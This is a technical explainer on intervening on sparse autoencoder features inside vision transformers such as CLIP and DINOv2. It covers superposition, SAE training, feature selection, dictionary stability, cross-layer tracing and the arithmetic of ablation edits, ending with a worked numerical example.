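# Editing sparse features inside vision transformers to test what causes their outputs

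## Vision transformers, sparse features and what an intervention tests

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) took a photograph that an image model had labelled "blue jay" and turned down one of the model's internal features, which responds to blue feathers. The model then predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

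Feature editing is a way to study how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Here the network is a vision transformer (ViT), an image model that splits a picture into patches and processes one vector per patch through a stack of layers. A second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites those vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many features match something a person can name, such as sand or a bed. Researchers change one feature while the ViT runs, leaving everything else alone, and compare the outputs with and without the change.

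### From an image to an output

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the ViT by feeding image patches instead of words to a transformer, the architecture behind language models. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the model cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of fixed width, 768 numbers in the base-sized model, and the model adds a learned position embedding to encode the patch's place in the picture. These vectors are the patch tokens. The model puts one more learned vector, the CLS (class) token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out identical for every image and comes to summarise the picture as the layers add information to it.

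The 197 vectors then pass through the layers, of which the base model has 12. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for every token it computes a set of weights over all the tokens, and adds up their linearly transformed vectors in those proportions. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what was already there:

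$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ stands for the token vectors after layer $\ell$, MSA for multi-head self-attention (several attention computations in parallel) and LN for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector. The running sum for each token is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector. All later computation uses this sum, so it is a convenient place to intervene. If we subtract a vector at layer 8, layers 9 to 12 compute with the altered value.

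The last component is the task head, which turns the final vectors into labels, a segmentation map or text. A classification head usually takes only the CLS token and maps it to one score per class. A segmentation head uses the patch tokens to label each region of the image. The one Stevens and colleagues trained applies the same linear layer to each patch token to produce 151 scores.

The effect of an edit depends on which tokens the head reads. If the head reads only the CLS token, an edit to only the patch tokens can reach the output only through attention in the remaining layers. Editing the patches after the last attention block therefore cannot change the predicted class, even if the feature was important in earlier layers. The same edit would directly affect a segmentation head that reads the patch tokens.

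### CLIP and DINOv2

This work repeatedly uses two families of pretrained ViT. One is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder, which is a ViT in the versions relevant here, and a text encoder. Both produce vectors in a shared space. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. Each batch had 32,768 true pairs and therefore about a billion mismatched ones.

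Classification then requires no labelled images. The experimenter writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP predicts the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. A softmax converts the scaled similarities into probabilities. The best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This is useful for feature editing because researchers can choose any list of possible outputs, and so can score an edit against a vocabulary of thousands of words. CLIP's image encoder also works with an ordinary trained head, which the blue jay experiment used.

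Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained their models at Meta on 142 million images and no text. Training uses two versions of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The two receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's CLS output. The student also receives images with some patches masked and learns to match the teacher's outputs at those positions, which the teacher receives unmasked. This second objective trains the patch tokens directly, which helps with pixel-level tasks such as segmentation. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so its labels have to come from a head trained afterwards.

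The training data may also affect which features an SAE finds. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on both models and found a CLIP feature that fires on pictures of car crashes, plane crashes and cartoon crashes, while the closest DINOv2 feature did not fire reliably on the same pictures. They attribute the difference to CLIP's language supervision. They could well be right, but they inspected only a small number of features by hand, and the absence of a "crash" feature from one dictionary of 24,576 features is weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concept.

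### Why neurons make poor handles

A single neuron, one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP, is the obvious thing to edit, but most neurons respond to several things. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, described CLIP's neurons by the texts that best match their contribution to the output, and found individual neurons that cover unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. For one neuron in layer 9 of a base-sized CLIP model, the top descriptions include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Switching off that neuron would test the effects of all of these at once.

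The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network that gives each concept its own direction and allows a little overlap can therefore hold far more concepts than it has neurons. The overlap causes few problems when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input, because two concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere. In the small networks, superposition appeared as the inputs became sparser. Elhage and colleagues say they do not know how far the details carry over to large models.

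*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It places three colour features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The two coordinates act as neurons, so there are more features than neurons. The first coordinate is 1 for pure red and −1/2 for both pure green and pure blue, so it cannot represent a single colour. Different colours can also land on the same point. A dark red with red, green and blue amounts of (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0). Sparsity makes the features recoverable, because if at most two of the three colours can be present at a time, salmon is ruled out and each point has exactly one reading.

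The residual stream is harder to interpret than the MLP. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, which gives its axes some special status. The residual stream's axes have no such status, because rotating the whole space leaves the model's function unchanged if the weights that read from it and write to it are adjusted to match. There is therefore no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything, and the meaningful directions, if they exist, have to be found another way.

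### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns those directions from data. Researchers run a large set of images through the ViT, save the activation vectors from one layer, and train the SAE (on 100 million vectors, in the work of Stevens and colleagues) to rebuild each vector from a few active features. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a list of feature values and the decoder turns the list back into a vector:

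$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every feature value is zero or positive. The offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the same for all inputs, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ sets how strong the evidence for each feature has to be before it fires. Column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $d_j$ below, is the decoder direction of feature $j$: the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction for each unit of its value. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for vectors of 768 coordinates, a dictionary 32 times as large as the space it describes. Written out in full, the decomposition is

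$$x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + e$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. The encoder and the decoder are separate matrices. One determines when a feature fires, the other what the feature contributes when it does, and nothing guarantees that the two agree.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

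The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The L1 term, a constant λ times the sum of the feature values, penalises activity and drives most values to zero. Researchers use it as a substitute for L0, the number of active features on a token, which is what they want to keep small. Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly because a small change in a feature value almost never changes the count.

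The stand-in also shrinks the values of features that ought to be active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage on a toy network. Bal refitted the values for best reconstruction while holding the set of active features fixed, and the values rose by 22.5%. If a feature's value is too low, an edit that sets it to zero subtracts too little, and some of the concept stays in the reconstruction error.

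A TopK SAE avoids the penalty by keeping only the k largest feature values on each token and zeroing the rest, so k fixes L0 in advance. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which trains at several levels of sparsity at once and learns a hierarchy of features from coarse to fine.

"Sparse" is a relative term here. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active features per patch token in CLIP, against 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2, a language model. This count, L0, depends on how heavily training penalised activity, so the difference between images and text only partly explains the gap. Still, when several hundred features are active on one patch, removing one leaves the rest in place, quite possibly including others that encode nearly the same thing.

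### Correlation, effect and use

Suppose a feature fires on image patches that show blue feathers. Someone might claim that the feature correlates with blue feathers, that changing it changes the model's output, or that the model normally uses it to produce that output. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the next.

Observation alone can show that a feature correlates with a concept. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for DINOv2 features that fire on exactly the ImageNet classes under one broader concept. In layer 36 they found 90 features that each cover such a group completely, including features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. These features matched the concepts far better than random directions did. But the researchers didn't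 change anything inside the model, so their measurements would be the same even if no later layer or head used the whale feature.

To test whether sparse features affect the output, Joseph and colleagues fixed them at a value of 150 on all patches, above which larger values made no further difference. Fixing one feature this way concentrated CLIP's probabilities on the word "dragon". This is good evidence that the feature can change the output, but it is little evidence of what happens in an ordinary picture of a dragon, where the feature's value may be far from 150 and other features may account for most of the output.

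Testing the claim about normal use calls for something closer to removal, in which an experimenter takes away a feature on images that naturally activate it and checks whether the output changes. The blue jay experiment has this form. A change in the predicted direction supports the claim. The absence of a change is harder to interpret, because networks store information redundantly and later layers can compensate for a missing part, an effect called self-repair. A component can therefore matter a good deal and still appear dispensable when removed. Gandelsman and colleagues demonstrated this problem in CLIP. When they replaced the outputs of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages and let the rest of the model recompute, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged out only the contributions those neurons make through later attention heads, without letting anything downstream adjust,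 accuracy was 29.6%.

Steering and removing the same feature can lead to opposite conclusions about it. Bal trained SAEs on a toy network whose true features were known, and matched each one to the nearest decoder direction. Of 22 close matches in a well-trained SAE, 2 were inert, meaning that the SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 were inert. For five pairs of true features, removal had exactly zero effect, while steering along the same decoder direction strongly moved the intended output. This happened because the toy network had stored the two features in each pair as opposite ends of one line, the matching score ignored the sign, and the encoder fired at only one end. Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 and found 1 inert feature among 7 matches, too few to estimate a rate.

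None of this work was done on a ViT, and vision researchers who choose a feature by viewing the patches on which it fires have already ruled out features that never fire. Even so, a dramatic steering result still cannot replace a removal test in vision work.

All of these tests rely on the same subtraction. Let $x$ be the activation vectors of an image at the edited layer, $x'$ the same vectors after the edit, and $M$ everything that follows, including the task head. The effect of the edit is

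$$\Delta = M(x') - M(x)$$

that is, the output after the edit minus the output before it, on the same image, with the rest of the input and all the weights fixed. If the probability of "blue jay" went from 0.80 to 0.30, the effect on that output would be −0.50. For a segmentation map the subtraction happens patch by patch, and a caption needs a numerical score before there is anything to subtract. A comparison between photographs of blue birds and grey birds would not measure this quantity, since the birds also differ in shape, pose and background.

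With the image and the weights fixed, only the edit can have caused the difference, but it remains unclear which aspect of the edit was responsible. Removing the blue-feather direction also moves the activation vector, perhaps to a point no real image would produce, and a move of that size might have changed the label regardless of its direction. Averaging over images can also hide effects. Joseph and colleagues average the signed differences and then take the absolute value, so a feature that raises a word's probability on half the images and lowers it equally on the other half scores zero. Their steerability score avoids this by squaring each difference before averaging.

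### The first experiments

Researchers had established SAEs on language models before anyone tried them on ViTs. In 2024 Hugo Fry trained one on layer 22 of a large CLIP model. The documentation for saev, Stevens's software package for training SAEs on ViTs, describes Fry's work as the first public work of its kind. Fry inferred what features mean from the images that activate them most, which is correlational evidence.

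Interventions followed within months. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE with 163,840 features on CLIP's embeddings of 1.4 million images; about 58,000 of the features ever fired. Daujotas then edited individual features of an embedding, added the reconstruction error back, and passed the result to Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that generates pictures from CLIP embeddings. The edits could change the time of day, the number of objects or the subject of the picture. Daujotas also added each of 200 randomly sampled features to a standard template image at 7.5 times the feature's highest natural value, and a human rater judged that 88% of the resulting pictures clearly showed the intended change. However, the edits were made to CLIP's final output, so they test how Kandinsky responds to an altered embedding but not how the ViT computes with its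 features.

In 2025 several groups moved the edit inside the ViT and measured the effects on standard vision tasks. Stevens and colleagues showed that feature edits affect both classification and segmentation, using worked examples such as the blue jay and a "sand" feature rather than counts over many images. Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 features in layer 11 of CLIP and found that 1,322 passed their threshold for steerability. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* showed that edits to a CLIP encoder can steer the text output of LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input. Finding a feature worth editing was still slow, and Stevens and colleagues list the need for manual exploration among the main limits of their approach.

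## Choosing the layer, the dictionary and the features to edit

Before editing, an experimenter must choose a layer, an SAE trained on that layer, and one or more features from its dictionary. With a poor choice, the experimenter can miss a concept that the model uses or mistake simple arithmetic for an experimental result.

### Early and late layers

An edit to an early layer passes through most of the network, so the measured effect includes everything that later layers do with the feature. Those layers also have more opportunity to compensate for its loss. Early features also tend to be simple, so an experimenter who wants to remove "graffiti" is unlikely to find a feature for it in an early layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports hand annotations of about 6,600 features across all layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on labelled images.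 Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects and other high-level concepts were common in late ones. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the patch grid.

Late layers have features closer to the output classes, but an edit there tests less of the network. Suppose that only a linear head follows the edit, with weight vector $w_c$ and bias $b_c$ for class $c$. The logit of the class (its score before the softmax) is $w_c \cdot x + b_c$. Setting feature $j$ to zero subtracts $f_j(x)\,d_j$ from the activation vector, so the logit changes by

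$$\Delta_c = -f_j(x)\,(w_c \cdot d_j)$$

If the feature value is 4 and the dot product is 0.3, removing the feature lowers the logit by 1.2. One matrix multiplication gives the dot products for every feature and every class, so running the edited model adds no new information. A layer normalisation before the head makes the formula approximate, because removing a feature also changes how the vector is rescaled. In the "sand" experiment, Stevens and colleagues edited DINOv2 just before its final transformer layer. One round of attention and one MLP lay between the edit and the linear head, so the experiment tested only a short part of the network's own computation.

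The best layer to edit depends on the cue being targeted and partly on how the features are chosen. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed features in CLIP to stop irrelevant cues from affecting its classifications, this worked best at layers 7 and 8 for hair colour and at layer 2 for land or water backgrounds. They suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate early, before they become entangled with others. When they loosened their rule for choosing features, the best layers became 9 for hair colour and 5 for backgrounds. A result from one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others.

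### What the dictionary was trained on

An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something that never appears in its training images. Joseph and colleagues trained general-purpose SAEs on ImageNet, and others on the two datasets they wanted to study: CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and Waterbirds, which places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Training on a narrower dataset lets an SAE use its whole dictionary for relevant differences, but its features will probably work less well on other images.

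The choice of training tokens also matters. Stevens and colleagues trained on patch tokens alone. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) used only CLS tokens. The annotated features above came from SAEs trained on every token. An SAE trained on one kind of token may describe the other badly, because the two activate features differently. Joseph and colleagues found that in CLIP the CLS token activates few features in early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7, while patch tokens activate many throughout, especially near the centre of the image. A dictionary trained on patches is therefore a poor fit for a late edit to a classifier that reads only the CLS token.

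Width, the number of features in the dictionary, trades off against sparsity. Widening the dictionary or allowing more active features per token reduces the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that feature edits cannot change. The study that produced the 6,600 annotations tried a range of both settings and kept SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed a wider dictionary or more active features to reach that level, though the last two layers needed fewer. Using the same settings at every layer therefore gives dictionaries of unequal quality, which can affect comparisons between layers.

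The number of active features also affects how much one edit can do. As noted in the previous section, Joseph and colleagues counted about 300 to 700 per patch token in CLIP, against 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. If 500 active features had equal values and perpendicular directions, each would account for 1/500 of the squared length of the reconstruction (measured from the fixed offset), and removing one would shift the vector by $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 4%, of its length. With 30 active features, the shift would be about 18%. Real values are far from equal, and an experimenter would normally pick a feature with a larger value. Still, removing a single feature from CLIP may be too small an edit to change the label, even if the model uses that feature.

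Training settings affect these counts, and the GPT-2 figures come from public SAEs trained by other people. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on a similar CLIP model. The dictionary explained 92% of the variance in the second-to-last layer with only about 116 active features per token.

### Four ways to pick features

The simplest method is to look at the images that activate a feature most strongly, name what they share, and keep the feature if the name fits the hypothesis. In early layers the experimenter also needs to see the individual patches, because a feature may fire on only one of them. The top images can also show that a guess about a feature is wrong. Stevens and colleagues looked for a DINOv2 feature matching CLIP's "Brazil" feature and found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but its strongest ImageNet examples were lamps.

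Starting from the image of interest is often quicker. In the interface that Stevens and colleagues built, a user marks some patches, such as the wing of the blue jay. The program sums each feature's values over the marked patches, ranks the features by their totals and retrieves other images on which the top features fire strongly. These features are active on the marked patches but not necessarily specific to them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a strong positive correlation between how often a feature fires and its average value, so ranking by raw value will tend to favour features that fire on many kinds of images.

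A comparison between two groups of images deals with this problem. Let $D_A$ be images with some attribute, such as blond hair, and $D_{\bar A}$ images without it. Joseph and colleagues select the features

$$F = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)] + \tau \,\}$$

that is, every feature whose mean value is higher in the first group by more than a threshold τ. A feature that is equally active in both groups drops out, however large its values. The rule is only as clean as the groups, though. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender, which is why the dataset is useful for studying spurious cues, and so a comparison of blond and non-blond people can also select features for gender. For typographic attacks, where a word written on a picture misleads CLIP, the researchers could avoid this confound. They added text to copies of the same images,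 so the two groups differed in nothing else.

The threshold is an absolute difference, so a feature with small values can fail it even if it separates the two groups perfectly. To remove hair colour and backgrounds, Joseph and colleagues tried thresholds from one millionth to 1, zeroed the features each one selected, and kept the thresholds that gave the best classification accuracy on validation images. Because the final choice also depended on the model's output, only separate test images, which they had, can give a fair measure of the effect.

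Attribution uses the output from the start. It estimates how much the output would change if a feature moved to a reference value, without running a separate edit for each feature. For one feature on one token, a simple form is

$$a_j = (f_j(x) - \tilde f_j)\,(\nabla_x m \cdot d_j)$$

where $m$ is the output of interest, $\nabla_x m$ is its gradient with respect to the activation vector, and $\tilde f_j$ is the reference, for instance the feature's median over a dataset. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, and with it the scores of all features. If only a linear head follows and the reference is zero, the score is exactly the logit that ablation would remove. Otherwise it assumes that the network responds in a straight line, which gets less plausible as the edit gets larger or the remaining network deeper. Gradients in ViTs are also noisy. A shortlist from attribution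 still needs real edits.

### Detecting a concept is not the same as changing the output

The first three methods select features that are active when a concept is present. Whether a feature is active depends on the encoder, but the effect of editing it depends on its decoder direction and on whether later layers are sensitive to that direction. In the formula above, a feature with a large value still scores zero if $\nabla_x m \cdot d_j$ is zero. For example, a feature might detect blue feathers perfectly while the classifier relies on a different direction.

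Joseph and colleagues found that editing some of CLIP's features had little or no effect on its word probabilities, even at the maximum strength they used. They point out that a feature might matter only in combination with others, and that their list of 5,000 words might lack a term for what the feature represents.

Liu, Wang and Zou tested the assumption more directly in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), though only in language models. They started from the 100 features that ranked highest on a statistical score such as the group difference, kept the top 50, and replaced the other 50 with random draws from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 repetitions, some of the altered sets steered the model better than the original 100. It isn't very surprising that some of 32 random draws did better, but they also found low-ranked features whose directions closely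 matched the concept. With the difference in means as the starting score, adding such neighbours modestly raised the success rate for steering sentiment, from 59.7% to 62.7% in one model and from 46.9% to 47.5% in the other. The ranking is useful, but the top feature isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Naming a feature from the patches where it is most active can also produce the wrong name. By the later layers, attention has moved information between patches, so a patch token may hold evidence from elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) introduces Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), a method for finding the source of that evidence. It propagates relevance scores from one feature's value back through the SAE encoder and the ViT to the input patches, which gives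 a map of how much each patch contributed to the feature's firing. In one example, a "Despair" feature peaks on a patch of background floor, but the map highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

Han and colleagues checked the maps with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of their attribution score, and measured how quickly the feature's value recovered, using the area under the recovery curve. For comparison, they repeated the test with patches ordered by the feature's own value on them. Attribution order recovered the feature much faster across layers, with a modest improvement even for features that are active on the same patches as their evidence. Of the four attribution methods they tried, AttnLRP, which is designed for attention layers, did best.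 A mostly blank picture is an unusual input for CLIP, but this affects both orderings, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

To measure how often features fire away from their evidence, the researchers trained an SAE for each layer of a large CLIP model and manually inspected the first 100 features in each. Before layer 9 they found few mismatches, all of them features that fired only on the CLS token. The share of mismatches peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With 100 features, sampling error alone makes a true share of roughly 8% to 22% plausible, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. They also used Matryoshka SAEs, whose earliest features are trained to give a coarse reconstruction on their own, so the first 100 may not represent the rest of the dictionary.

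CaFE identifies what in the image causes a feature to fire. Its name can be a little misleading because the method doesn't measure the feature's effects later in the model. Measuring those still requires an edit.

To ablate a feature, the experimenter has to edit the tokens where it fires, even if the evidence for it is elsewhere in the image, because ablation subtracts nothing where the feature's value is zero. Zeroing "Despair" only on the patches showing the pills would leave it unchanged on the floor patches, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect. The safest default is to ablate the feature on every token, as Stevens and colleagues did when they suppressed "sand" on all patches, not just the ones they had selected. If the output is a segmentation map, the direct effect will then appear on the floor patches, so a change there is not a side effect merely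 because the pills are elsewhere. To test the role of the pills, the experimenter would have to cover them in the input image.

### Split features and unstable dictionaries

A concept may also be spread over several features. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrower ones. In CLIP, Choi and colleagues' method learned one "Golden Retriever" feature in a dictionary of 3,072 features. In a dictionary of 12,288, that feature corresponded to six, covering details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The six often fired on the same images. Removing one of them would leave most of the evidence for a retriever in place, and the weak effect might be mistaken for proof that the concept doesn't matter.

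Width alone does not determine whether a feature splits. Standard ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost exactly the same retriever feature at both sizes, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. An experimenter therefore has to look for related features in the dictionary being used. For typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues did this by adding every feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. This threshold is loose, although it is far above the similarity two random directions in 768 dimensions would normally have. It produced a set of 495 features out of 49,152. Editing a set that large can test whether the group affects the output, but not whether any particular feature in it does.

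Retraining the SAE adds a further complication, because a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by matching each feature in one dictionary to a partner in the other so as to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\!\left(d_j,\, d'_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

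Here $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching of the $n$ features, and a score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the score was about 0.5 across four runs on the same data. Fel and colleagues interpret this as roughly half the concepts staying the same between runs and half being replaced, but the same average could also result if every feature matched only moderately well. Choi and colleagues compared individual features in CLIP and found that about 4,000 of the 12,288 features in a ReLU SAE had matches above 0.7 in the other runs.

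Fel and colleagues proposed to remedy this by forcing every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. Their dictionaries then agreed much better between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the comparison was seriously flawed because all the runs had started from the same decoder directions, so the dictionaries agreed perfectly before training began. When they gave each run its own random start, in a small language model, the constrained dictionaries ended up further apart than ordinary TopK ones (a mean distance of about 0.35 against 0.17). They also showed that cosine similarity overstates agreement when activation vectors share a large common offset. In DINOv2, subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.30 to about zero. These results leave little reason to think that the constraint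 itself made the dictionaries more stable.

Choi and colleagues instead replaced the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, finds the feature values for each activation vector by solving a small optimisation problem, then refits those values without the sparsity penalty. It also discourages similar features from firing together. They compared it with existing SAEs on CLIP, using three seeds, 12,288 features and about 128 active features per token. In the table, agreement of directions is the average cosine similarity of matched features, and agreement of values is the average correlation between their values on the same inputs. MP-SAE picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. iSAE is a TopK variant with a penalty that discourages different combinations of features from producing nearly the same vector.

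| Method | Agreement of directions | Agreement of values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.525 | 0.417 |
| TopK SAE | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.271 | 0.184 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.276 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.588 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 |

The MP-SAE row shows why checking directions alone isn't enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that dictionaries can look fairly stable while the feature values differ between runs. Ablation subtracts a feature's value times its direction, so two runs give the same edit only if their feature values and directions both match. ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train as a standard SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses less compute than ConSDL and ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which improved the agreement of directions in a language model. ConSDL's better agreement is encouraging, but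 two runs can also agree on a decomposition that the ViT doesn't use.

If removing a direction changes the label, that result holds even if another SAE would not have found the direction. To support a general claim such as "CLIP has a feature for blue feathers and uses it to recognise blue jays", an experimenter should also retrain the SAE with another seed, repeat the feature selection from scratch and check whether the new feature has a similar effect.

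### Tracing features across layers

All of this concerns one layer at a time. The residual replacement model links the dictionaries of successive layers, so that an experimenter can see which earlier features feed a later one. Its nodes are SAE features, each averaged over all tokens, along with a node for the reconstruction error in each layer. For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, the strength of the link is

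$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the class logit minus the average logit and $u'$ is the median value of $u$. This is the attribution formula again, restricted to the influence that passes through $d$. The procedure picks the features with the most influence on the class in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the start.

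For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the first six layers (0 to 5) mostly contribute features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, for round fruits in layer 8, and for Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9. Edits for "green" and "Granny Smith" therefore belong in different layers. Neighbouring layers often hold nearly parallel versions of the same feature, because the residual stream carries it forward. Other features combine several from an earlier layer. For example, two features in layer 3 have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62 with it. Matching decoder directions from layer to layer would miss part of how such combined features are built.

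The researchers also tested the traced features by intervening on them, using 1,500 ImageNet images. The selected features recovered 94% of the class score in the ViT trained on labels, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, compared with 27% to 30% for random selections. These scores are averages over selections of many sizes, up to the full dictionary. The readable diagrams keep only three features per layer, so the scores don't show that three features per layer explain a prediction.

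The small diagrams can still suggest good edits. In the one for "freight car", a graffiti feature in layer 9 feeds the freight-car feature in layer 10, alongside features for containers and wheels. The researchers used a single image per class to choose one such misleading feature for each of seven classes, then removed it. The classifier became better at telling real members of the class from pictures containing only the misleading cue (from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect separation), and its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. But because the model averages over tokens, it can't show which patches carried the graffiti signal or whether the signal passed through the CLS token. The experimenter has to check the feature values on each token before deciding where to edit.

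## Computing the edit: ablating, adding and clamping a feature

After choosing a layer and a feature, an experimenter can compute the edit in a few lines of arithmetic. The details matter because two edits both called "suppressing the feature" can move the activation vector by very different amounts.

### The six steps

Stevens and colleagues use one procedure for every task head:

1. Encode the activation vector $x$ into feature values $f$, and decode them into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
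2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change one or more feature values, which gives a new list $f'$.
4. Decode $f'$ into $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back: $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $x$ and on $x'$, and compare the outputs.

Writing out step 5 shows how little of this the edit really needs:

$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f' + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \underbrace{x - W_{\mathrm{dec}} f - b_{\mathrm{dec}}}_{e} = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(f' - f)$$

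The offset cancels, and so does every feature whose value stays the same. If only feature $j$ changes, what remains is

$$x' = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,d_j$$

The edit moves the activation vector along one decoder direction, by the change in the feature value. An experimenter can skip steps 2, 4 and 5 and apply this formula directly, using the encoder only to find the current value $f_j$. When Joseph and colleagues remove a set of features, the shifts for the individual features add up. The effects on the output may not, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear.

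### A worked example

Take an activation vector with two coordinates, $x = (3, 2)$, and an SAE with two features and no offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1, and the encoder gives the values 1.5 and 2. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 1.5\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 1.6)$$

and the error is $e = (0.3, 0.4)$. A linear head with weights $(1, 2)$ follows, so the logit for the unedited vector is $3 + 2 \times 2 = 7$.

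Setting feature 2 to zero and keeping the error gives

$$x' = (3, 2) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.4)$$

with a logit of 2.6. The logit has fallen by 4.4, which is the feature value (2) times the dot product of the head weights and $d_2$ (2.2).

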